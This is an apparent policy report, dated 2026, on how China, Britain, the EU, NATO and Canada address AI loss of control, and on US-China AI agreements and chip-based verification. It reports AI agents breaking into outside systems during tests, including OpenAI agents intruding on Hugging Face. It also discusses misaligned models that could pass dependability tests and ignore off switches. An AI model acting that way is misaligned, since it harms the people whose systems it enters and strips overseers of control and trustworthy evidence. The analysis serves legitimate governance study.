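China, Britain and the European Union have all named loss of control as a danger of civilian AI, in plainer terms than American defence policy uses. In all three, civilian bodies are mainly responsible for addressing the danger, and little of their work binds the armed forces. Britain comes closest to linking this work to defence, because its defence plan helps pay for a team to handle incidents involving AI agents, but that team will serve the whole government.

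### China's civilian framework

In September 2025 two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework. Researchers from universities and from companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that a new appendix on trustworthy AI lists loss of control first. The appendix says people should make the final decision at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

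The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, mentioned that AI might become self-aware and escape human control, but listed this as an indirect social effect, alongside unemployment and students losing their creativity. The second version adds practical measures. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists a way to restore an earlier version of a model during development, checks on outside tools before deployment, and logs of what a system does once deployed. These measures would help after an ordinary error as well as if an AI escaped human control.

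Readers outside China can easily misjudge how much of this concerns misalignment. The framework also uses "loss of control" to mean losing control over knowledge about missiles and weapons of mass destruction, which terrorists might learn to make from a model. That is misuse, and the proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material out of training data. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, counts both such misuse and uncontrollable AI behaviour as existential risks. The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it can mean safety or security.

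The framework is not binding, and loss of control is one of nearly thirty risks in it. China's binding AI rules have so far dealt mainly with politically sensitive content. But Chinese regulators can turn guidance into rules quickly. Within four months of the first version, the standards body had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, which cover the labelling of AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second version, the body invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI systems by their intelligence, their use and the scale of that use.

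China Daily (2025) quotes Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who wrote on the regulator's website that the framework protects national security, social stability and "the long-term survival of humanity". The regulator chose to publish his commentary, but it is not official policy. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, in both its speeches and its practice.

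### China's armed forces

The internet regulator has no authority over the People's Liberation Army, which answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission. Under the framework, regulators are asked to adapt the grading system to their own sectors. A military version would have to come from the Commission, and there is no public sign of one.

China's diplomats call for human control of military AI. In a 2021 position paper submitted to the United Nations, they said that people should be able to suspend a weapon at any time. In 2022 they proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which they described by five features: the weapon is lethal, acts without any human involvement, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The inability to stop the weapon and the unexpected learning together come close to describing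 loss of control. However, the proposal is usually read as banning only weapons that have all five features. On that reading, it would allow any weapon with a working off switch, however much the weapon learned, and would ban almost nothing that an army would want to build.

Chinese military writers worry mostly about error. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI in warfare. The writers complained of poor data, vulnerable networks and AI systems that commanders could not trust. They saw these faults as obstacles to the army's goal of "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI supports everything from reconnaissance to command. An army with such doubts has reason to test its systems carefully, but also to use them far more once they seem reliable.

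Civilian scholars in China have written about the danger of AI in a crisis. In June 2026 a centre at Fudan University warned that officers who trust model outputs too much, or have no second system to check them against, could mistake a local clash for a strategic signal. It added that rivals know little about how much human oversight the other keeps, and lack stable channels for reporting accidents. The centre was writing about American policy, but its argument applies equally to the People's Liberation Army, which publishes less about its systems than the Pentagon does.

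### Britain's civilian agencies

Britain's main source of expertise is the AI Security Institute, a research body inside the civilian science department. It grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and it tests frontier models and works with their developers on security and alignment. In May 2026 it reported that the length of the cyber tasks these models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is more than a fivefold increase each year. The newest models were ahead of that trend.

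The AI minister gave Parliament a detailed account of the summer's break-ins by AI agents, including one during the institute's own tests. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) stressed that every incident began in a test or development environment, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. He said that existing best practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". This supports the view that ordinary security engineering can contain most failures.

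According to the same statement, the organisations affected had all met the cybersecurity standards of their own countries. Both claims can be true if the official standards fall short of best practice, or if the better precautions were needed at the laboratories running the agents. Either way, a government that checked only for compliance would not have foreseen the incidents. The institute stopped the relevant tests after its own incident, published an investigation and began tightening its limits on internet access.

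By October the government was explicitly naming AI loss of control as a risk. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) defines it as autonomous systems evading human oversight. Ministers said they would consider adding protection against it to a cybersecurity bill that covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and would look at how to report near misses. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, are working out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. They expect such an incident could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

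The strongest warning came at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which the institute's two directors addressed the prospect of AI systems improving themselves without people. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they wrote that this had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, and they found "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They gave no probability, but the warning still matters because it came from a government body that tests the models itself and has nothing to sell.

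Burnham responded by creating a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check developers' work, and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors while serving the public. Burnham plans to seek international agreement on these aims when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

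The UK government's recent funding for AI safety covers several dangers. The Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier models, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. Burnham announced the measures days after a cyberattack on the pensions ministry that he said AI had assisted. The attack apparently involved people misusing AI, and much of the new money would go on preventing similar attacks. No published figure shows how much is for preventing loss of control of AI systems.

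### Britain's armed forces

According to Black (2025), in *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI*, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI strategy treats AI as a family of general-purpose technologies, which Black compares to the combustion engine and the internet. If the comparison is right, a ministry's main job is to adopt AI well and adjust to what others do with it. But the comparison leaves out what worries the AI Security Institute most about advanced AI, which is that it might resist correction.

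Parliament has pressed the ministry mainly about weapons. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. The committee called for a working definition of autonomous weapons, human control at every stage of a weapon's life, and an international effort to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. In its reply the government declined to adopt an official definition and repeated a promise from the 2022 strategy to keep "human political control" of Britain's nuclear weapons at all times. This promise covers the order to fire but leaves room for AI in the warning and assessment before it, where false information can do the most damage.

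Since November 2024 the ministry has also had a directive on dependable AI, which makes named officials responsible for an AI system's risks throughout its life. The directive could apply to a misaligned model, since such a model would not be dependable, but officials would first have to discover the misalignment. The usual evidence of dependability is good behaviour in tests, which a misaligned model could also show.

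In March 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office commissioned RAND Europe to study how military AI might create risks on a strategic scale. The resulting study, *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), reported "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects as one of its most important findings. The researchers thought a first ranking of the issues was possible, provided that officials revised it as evidence improved. They also thought that whether the most urgent issues became risks or opportunities would depend on how quickly and effectively states adapted.

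The UK government's newest plan, *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), mostly favours moving quickly. It covers £298 billion of spending over four years, including more than £5 billion for autonomous systems. Its chapter on AI says that whoever gets new technology to the front fastest will win. A new unit called Taskforce RAID has £100 million, reports directly to the head of the armed forces and has special freedom from normal procedures. Its work includes swarms of AI-enabled drones and software that combines intelligence reports.

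The taskforce will work in sprints of six to nine months. If the institute's figure for cyber tasks holds, the length of the cyber tasks that available models can do will more than double during even the shortest sprint. A safety test done at the start would then provide little evidence about a newer model that the taskforce adopted halfway through.

The chapter also sets aside £100 million for Project FRONTIER and other measures to drive "preparedness for Transformational AI". It does not define the phrase, though this sounds like planning for AGI. It describes the project as a source of decision-support software at every level of secrecy, and links the funding to a shortage of computing power. This suggests the ministry is preparing to use very capable AI, and perhaps to avoid being harmed by it. The chapter does not mention loss of control. It promises new policies on dependable and responsible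 AI, mainly because the ministry needs the trust of its staff and the public.

In the UK government's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*, the defence secretary announced £115 million "to raise our defences against the threats of AI". Narayan told Parliament that the money would pay for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The first is largely about misuse. Together, the two programmes will get about 4p of every £100 in the plan, while autonomous systems will get more than 40 times as much. The comparison gives some idea of the ministry's priorities, although a response team does not need to cost as much as a fleet of drones.

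### Whether British policy on loss of control reaches the forces

The defence plan's funding for incident response is the clearest link between the two sides of British policy, and the intelligence agencies provide another. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, spoke of "potentially catastrophic risks" from AI. Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* reports her saying that self-improving AI was imminent and that governments needed ways to stop its capabilities from surging beyond human control. Most of the threats she listed were forms of misuse, such as attacks on infrastructure and AI-designed biological weapons, but she also named loss of control as a separate danger, which few security chiefs had done.

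The Ministry of Defence has a less visible role in this work. It was not among the four bodies that issued the October announcement, which did not say what the armed forces would do if AI agents spread through a military network. The cybersecurity bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but ministers have promised only to review whether the new rules should apply to the government's own services. A civilian hospital could therefore have stricter duties to report a rogue agent than an army headquarters, at least in public law.

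Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, argue for mandatory testing of military AI and more openness about how the forces use it. They point to the harm that other countries' forces have already done to civilians. In July 2026 a Russian drone acting without human involvement killed three Ukrainians, reportedly the first such deaths recorded in that war. Meanwhile, the new British government has moved quickly. In August it became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on real battlefield data, and in September it agreed a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

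Battlefield data would make a model less dependent on war games, a dependence that Norbert Wiener identified as a weakness in 1960. But a model trained on the war in Ukraine has learned from one war against one enemy, and British forces might use it in a very different war.

Cole and Wilkinson also describe fears in Westminster that Washington could switch off technology on which British forces rely. A recent case gives those fears some basis. According to the Fudan centre, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that export controls would cover its most advanced models everywhere outside the United States, and the company then disabled them worldwide while it sought a way to restore access. A British unit that relied on one of these models for its planning would have lost access to it without warning. But a supplier's ability to switch off a model is also a safeguard against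 loss of control. Britain would want suppliers to have that ability, but it would also want a say over its use, which a customer of a foreign company can get only by contract or treaty.

### NATO and the European Union

NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. Allies committed to six principles, of which the most relevant is "governability", which requires that people can detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. American rules on autonomous weapons use almost the same words, and both depend on the off switch working. NATO also relies on each member to apply the principle, because most of the alliance's forces and equipment belong to its members.

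NATO's allies may have more to fear from interference. A report from the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, argues that military AI does not create new kinds of vulnerability but makes the consequences of old ones worse. If commanders depend on AI to understand a situation and make decisions, an enemy who corrupts its data can affect the whole alliance under pressure. This argument against treating AI as unique is persuasive for tampering but fits misalignment less well, because a fault that arises in training involves no intruder.

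The European Union addresses loss of control in its rules for civilian AI but exempts military systems. A European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) briefing notes that the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, excludes military use. The exclusion covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. Lawmakers justified it on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of member states. In 2025 the EU also published a code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which lists loss of control as one of four risks they should assess.

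The word "exclusively" lets some of the civilian rules reach defence indirectly. If a European army buys a chatbot that is also sold to the public, the developer will already have had to assess the model for the civilian market. The army benefits from this assessment, but no EU regulator checks what the army then connects the model to. A version made only for soldiers would be outside the act altogether, so the act would not require its developer to assess it.

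Some experts think the act may still influence later rules on military AI. The European Parliament has passed resolutions calling for regulation of military AI and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but it cannot impose either on national armies by itself.

### Canada

Canada's government has taken part in one of the most direct official discussions of rogue AI. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a one-day workshop in Ottawa with a research institute, the Centre for International Governance Innovation. About 30 people attended, among them security and intelligence officials. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, published the results in 2026. The workshop considered five versions of the world in 2030:

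| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | About as capable as today, easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious precipice | Advanced, mostly controllable | People gradually hand over decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | A very fast war |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Worldwide tyranny |
| Rogue superintelligence | One or more that nobody can control | An existential threat to humanity |

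The scenarios vary in how fast AI improves, how well people can control it and how many developers lead the field. The sensible policies conflict, from promoting adoption in the first scenario to preventing anyone from building the system described in the last. A government cannot know which future it is heading for, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise preparing for all of them. Workshop participants raised more specific recommendations, including barring any actor from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process judged the risk tolerable. They also raised limiting AI in key military decisions and considering agreed procedures for sabotage and retaliation, an idea the report connects to the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

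None of these recommendations is Canadian government policy, and some participants may not have agreed with them. The workshop also did not estimate how likely the scenarios were. It was useful to officials because it distinguished a superintelligence that its owner abuses from one that no one effectively controls.

Evidence to Canada's Parliament has included the more familiar dangers of AI misuse. A witness quoted on openparliament.ca, asked about hostile states, said AI could be the "ultimate underminer of sovereignty" and mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but was not certain that AI made a major cyberattack more likely. Canada has a civilian AI safety institute, founded in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, but its published work on rogue superintelligence has not led to a task for the country's armed forces.

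### Who names the risk, who is responsible and who pays

| | Names loss of control | Makes a defence body responsible | Funds work on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, in a voluntary civilian framework | Not publicly | No published figure |
| United Kingdom | Yes, including the prime minister and the head of MI6 | No; the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre lead | Part of £115 million in the defence plan and part of £500 million in the Budget |
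| NATO | Only as "unintended" behaviour | Left to each member | No published figure |
| European Union | Yes, for the most capable civilian models | No; the AI Act excludes military systems | Civilian supervision only |
| Canada | Yes, in a workshop report that is not official policy | No | Part of a civilian institute's budget |

Public documents are a poor guide to secret plans, especially in China, where the Central Military Commission may have issued military rules without publishing them. The table also favours governments that publish a lot. Britain's entries are based largely on announcements from the last three months of 2026, and ministers have not settled most of the details.

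Civilian control of AI safety research has some advantages. The UK's AI Security Institute can work with foreign laboratories and publish its mistakes, which a military unit might find difficult. Rivals are also less likely to confuse safety research with weapons research when civilians lead it. But defence ministries decide what their own AI systems can access, and civilian experts can do little about a system they are not allowed to examine.

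In the United States, Congress assigned planning for AGI to a committee of senior defence officials but did not ask them to consider misalignment. Britain has experts studying misalignment at the institute, but they have no announced role in approving military AI. The Ministry of Defence could cheaply fix part of this problem by letting the institute test the models the ministry buys, on secure networks, before Taskforce RAID uses them.

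## What states have agreed with one another

One country's rules would not reach a misaligned AI system that had spread abroad, and a state that held back on its own would have to trust its rivals to do the same. Governments have dealt with these problems mainly through statements about weapons. Many want limits on autonomous weapons, and several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. But as of early December 2026, no international agreement in force limited the capabilities of the AI systems anyone could build.

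### From Geneva to Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched, with Washington sending technical experts and Beijing sending political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that they differed because China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

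In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting, but they did not sign a treaty, define "control" or agree on a way to verify compliance. In mid-2026 it was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Geneva channel did not continue after the American presidency changed hands.

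The Lima statement covers the order to fire but not the steps that lead up to it. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise to keep human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. China has not joined that promise.

### The September agreement

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. This made agreement easier, but it also excluded the American policy that most affects how fast China can develop AI.

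Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments published what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a session in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "SI" wherever the Chinese text uses "AI". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, though it could take up superintelligence in the usual sense.

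The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum may matter as much as the AI channel, because a boarding like the one the American military nearly carried out in the spring would set off a military crisis whatever caused the mistake.

The agreement on incidents leaves out most of what an official would need to use it. Neither government has publicly defined an incident, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If an American company found that one of its agents had broken into a Chinese server and stayed for an hour, nobody could tell from the published text whether Washington would have to report the intrusion, or how soon.

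### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, he instead told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

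China's published account contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He does not mention military decisions, and Xinhua presents this as his view, not a joint commitment. Xinhua also reported in Korean that Trump wanted closer cooperation on SI, farm goods and energy. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

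Bessent described it in two ways. He first spoke of "any" military decision, but later in the interview he said that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A general who ordered an offensive and left software to choose the targets would comply with the second version but probably not the first. Even the first version requires only that a human be involved, and people were involved at every stage of the false report about the Chinese ship.

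Xi's statement is vaguer than Bessent's but broader, because keeping all AI under human control would include civilian AI. It therefore covers loss of control in a commercial data centre, which Bessent's does not. During the same visit, however, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, saying it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on minimum guardrails, but neither government has published a list of them.

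### Talks and votes at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and booby traps. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But members decide by consensus, so in practice any of them can block a new rule.

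Since 2024 a group of experts has worked on the elements of a possible agreement. Most participants favour banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. The group was due to finish in 2026 and report to a review conference that November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding ban by the end of 2026. That summer he repeated his call to prohibit "killer robots" (Kritski and Almeida, 2026, *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*). In early December no such treaty was in force. Any new protocol would bind only the states that ratified it.

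Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it elsewhere. When talks on landmines stalled in the same forum in the 1990s, a group of governments wrote a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A treaty made this way might stigmatise autonomous weapons but leave out the countries best able to build them.

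The General Assembly votes by majority, so it has been able to go further, but its resolutions on these subjects are recommendations.

| Resolution | Stage of the vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| AI in the military domain, 2024 | General Assembly | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 |
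| AI in nuclear command and control, 2025 | First Committee | 115 | 8 | 44 |

The First Committee, which handles disarmament, includes every member of the United Nations and votes on draft resolutions before the General Assembly does. The most important change was that the United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, opposed the one in 2025. It also joined Russia in voting against the resolution on nuclear command, which asked nuclear-armed states to keep AI-assisted systems under human control. The United States says it already follows that principle, so its vote is better evidence that it is reluctant to let other states set the terms than that it plans to automate launches.

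### Summits and declarations

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023, and the texts have since become more specific while fewer states have signed them. At the first summit, in The Hague, both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a more detailed document that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China declined. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final text, and neither the United States nor China, the countries that matter most to an arms race, was among them.

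The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and endorsing states commit to being able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control of decisions on nuclear use, but American officials removed that provision before other states joined.

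States have also made declarations on civilian AI. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This is the clearest recognition of misalignment that both the United States and China have signed, but it commits them to little beyond further discussion.

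The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His deadline falls during Britain's leadership of the G20, when Burnham hopes to reach an agreement of his own.

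| Agreement or proposal | What it mainly covers | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Nuclear decisions | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Risks of AI in general | No |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Military decisions, on Bessent's account | No published text |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Weapons | A new protocol would bind states that ratified it |
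| General Assembly resolutions | Weapons and military AI; nuclear command | No |
| Summits on responsible military AI | Military AI; nuclear decisions in the Seoul text | No |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Weapons and other military AI | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Development of advanced AI | No |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Development of advanced AI | No |
| Guterres's framework | Risks of AI in general | Undecided |

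### What rules on weapons leave out

People could lose control of a civilian AI system even if every army perfectly obeyed a rule on human control of weapons. Such a rule applies when a person or machine selects a target and attacks. An AI agent that copied itself from a company's laboratory to rented servers would not be doing this. It would not be a weapon, no soldier would have activated it, and no officer would be in a position to approve or refuse its actions.

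The rule also works only if the system obeys the human in charge, and a misaligned system might not. The Pentagon's requirement for off switches has the same weakness.

International bodies have widened the gap by treating civilian and military AI separately. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue, but confined both to non-military matters. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024 and will bind the states that ratify it, excludes national defence. The talks on autonomous weapons do not cover how companies train general-purpose models. The Pentagon has used models on classified networks from a company whose models civilians also use at work. A fault that arose in training would therefore fall under one set of talks in civilian use and another in military use, and neither could address it in both.

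These rules are still useful because they address errors that people act on and some forms of misuse, and they limit what a misaligned model could do if an army adopted it. Kritski and Almeida, who want binding limits on military AI, say their concern is harm from human use of AI, not "the fantasy of machines deciding to exterminate humanity". People who think that danger is real need a different agreement that covers the development of the most capable systems, whoever builds them.

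### What inspectors could count

Such an agreement would probably start with chips. Frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, which very few factories can make. Inspectors could register each chip when it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner claimed. They could also look for large data centres, which are hard to hide.

Inspectors could use the number of chips at a site to estimate the largest training run it could have carried out. The total number of operations in a run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed achieved, and the run's length in seconds. Suppose a treaty required states to declare any run above 10²⁶ operations. With 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent efficiency, a run of that size would take about 145 days. A hidden site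 with 1,000 such chips would need almost eight years.

That margin would shrink as methods improved. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year, then after four years the hidden site could match the larger run in about five weeks. A fixed limit on computing would therefore only delay such a site, and states would have to keep lowering it. They would also disagree about how fast to lower it, since the companies with the best methods have reasons to keep them secret.

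It is harder to find out what chips are doing than to locate them. Yonadav Shavit proposed one approach in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, and developers would keep records that let inspectors confirm the fingerprints came from a permitted run. Inspectors could check a sample of chips. If a secret run used 1 per cent of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one chip from that run about 95 per cent of the time. Sampling would not detect chips missing from the register, so counting chips at the factory matters more than any later inspection.

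| Object | What inspectors could establish | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many the factories made and where they are | Smuggled chips and those made before registration |
| Data centres | Location, size and power use | Which model is running |
| Training runs | Roughly how much computing a declared run used | Better methods, and runs split among small sites |
| Trained models | How a supplied copy behaves in tests | Other copies, hidden abilities and unintended goals |
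| Autonomous weapons | The number and type of vehicles | Whether software or a person selects the targets |

The last two rows are the most troublesome. A count of machines does not show how many copies of a model exist. A weapon that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that does not, so an army could show inspectors the version that waits and install the other the next morning. The army could keep records of who approved each attack, but it would be reluctant to show them to an enemy because they would also reveal how it finds targets.

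### Lessons from nuclear and biological arms control

Nuclear arms control has worked best when it limited things that could be counted. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads and carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. International inspectors also track the materials for a bomb, and treat about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough to make one. No comparable amount of computing marks the point at which an AI system becomes dangerous. Arms control also depends on continued political cooperation. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

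In biology, as in AI, the same equipment serves peaceful and hostile purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Kritski and Almeida cite it as an example of how scientific concern and international cooperation can establish a norm. Hardly any government now defends such weapons openly, but the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran an enormous secret programme for about two decades. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats and feared they would expose its commercial and defence secrets. AI companies would have similar fears about inspectors examining their training records.

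An AI agreement could borrow from both the nuclear and the biological weapons agreements. Chips are like nuclear material in that few places can make them, while software and expertise spread more like biological knowledge. States would probably have less time to respond to cheating on an AI agreement than on either of the others. A state that expelled nuclear inspectors would usually still have to enrich material and assemble a weapon, but one that expelled AI inspectors could switch a data centre from permitted work to a banned training run the same day.

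How much cheating states can tolerate depends on what they fear. Twenty hidden warheads would hardly change a balance between forces of more than a thousand, so inspectors did not have to find every warhead. If a single secret project could produce a decisive or uncontrollable superintelligence, inspectors would have to find it. If AI improves more slowly and no single breakthrough is decisive, the agreement might still hold even if inspectors missed some violations.

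### The case for modest steps

Since strict verification is a long way off, many American and Chinese specialists favour small measures that do not depend on it. A Tsinghua University expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping agreement between the two countries "unrealistic". She recommends exchanges on testing, joint exercises, shared terminology and ways to communicate about incidents. An American participant in unofficial talks, quoted in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), says the talks rest on mutual interest without mutual trust.

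A malfunction illustrates this interest. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing would have seen a sophisticated intrusion from American computers and could reasonably have suspected an American attack. A prompt warning, with technical details that Chinese engineers could check, might have prevented retaliation, whether a misaligned goal or a badly configured test had caused the intrusion.

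Two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are good precedents. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Both agreements gave leaders another source of information in a crisis, without removing any warheads or requiring inspectors.

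The United States and China still need to agree on shared definitions, and even their names for the dialogue differ, with one calling it "AI" and the other "SI". Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected the first talks to seek agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Without agreed terms, one government could report every event it considered a serious incident and the other could still accuse it of concealment.

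### Why they may fall short

A hotline is useful only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. An AI hotline also depends on the sender knowing about the incident, and in July OpenAI did not notice its own at first. A government might hesitate to admit that an American or Chinese model was out of control, or it might falsely blame a rogue agent for an attack it had ordered itself. To be believed, a warning would need to come with evidence such as logs, which would reveal something about the sender's own systems.

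Even a perfect channel would carry warnings only after a failure had begun. It would not slow development or weaken each government's reasons to hurry. The hotline did lead to limits, but the first agreement restricting American and Soviet missiles came nine years later. Nine years from September 2026 is 2035, three years after the median date at which IST's respondents expected human-level AI.

People who think the risk is high therefore want limits on development now, even if inspectors could enforce them only roughly, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has offered any. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China calls for human control but has not publicly proposed to let foreigners inspect its data centres.

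Modest steps could still make limits easier to reach if the American and Chinese governments chose them for that purpose. Joint exercises would show whether each side's engineers could recognise the other's evidence, and any later ceiling on training runs would require a shared method of measuring them. Export controls make even a shared method awkward, because Chinese officials would be describing their computing power to a government that is trying to restrict it. The incident channel would be simpler to start with. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could name the offices that will run the channel and set a deadline for the first test message.
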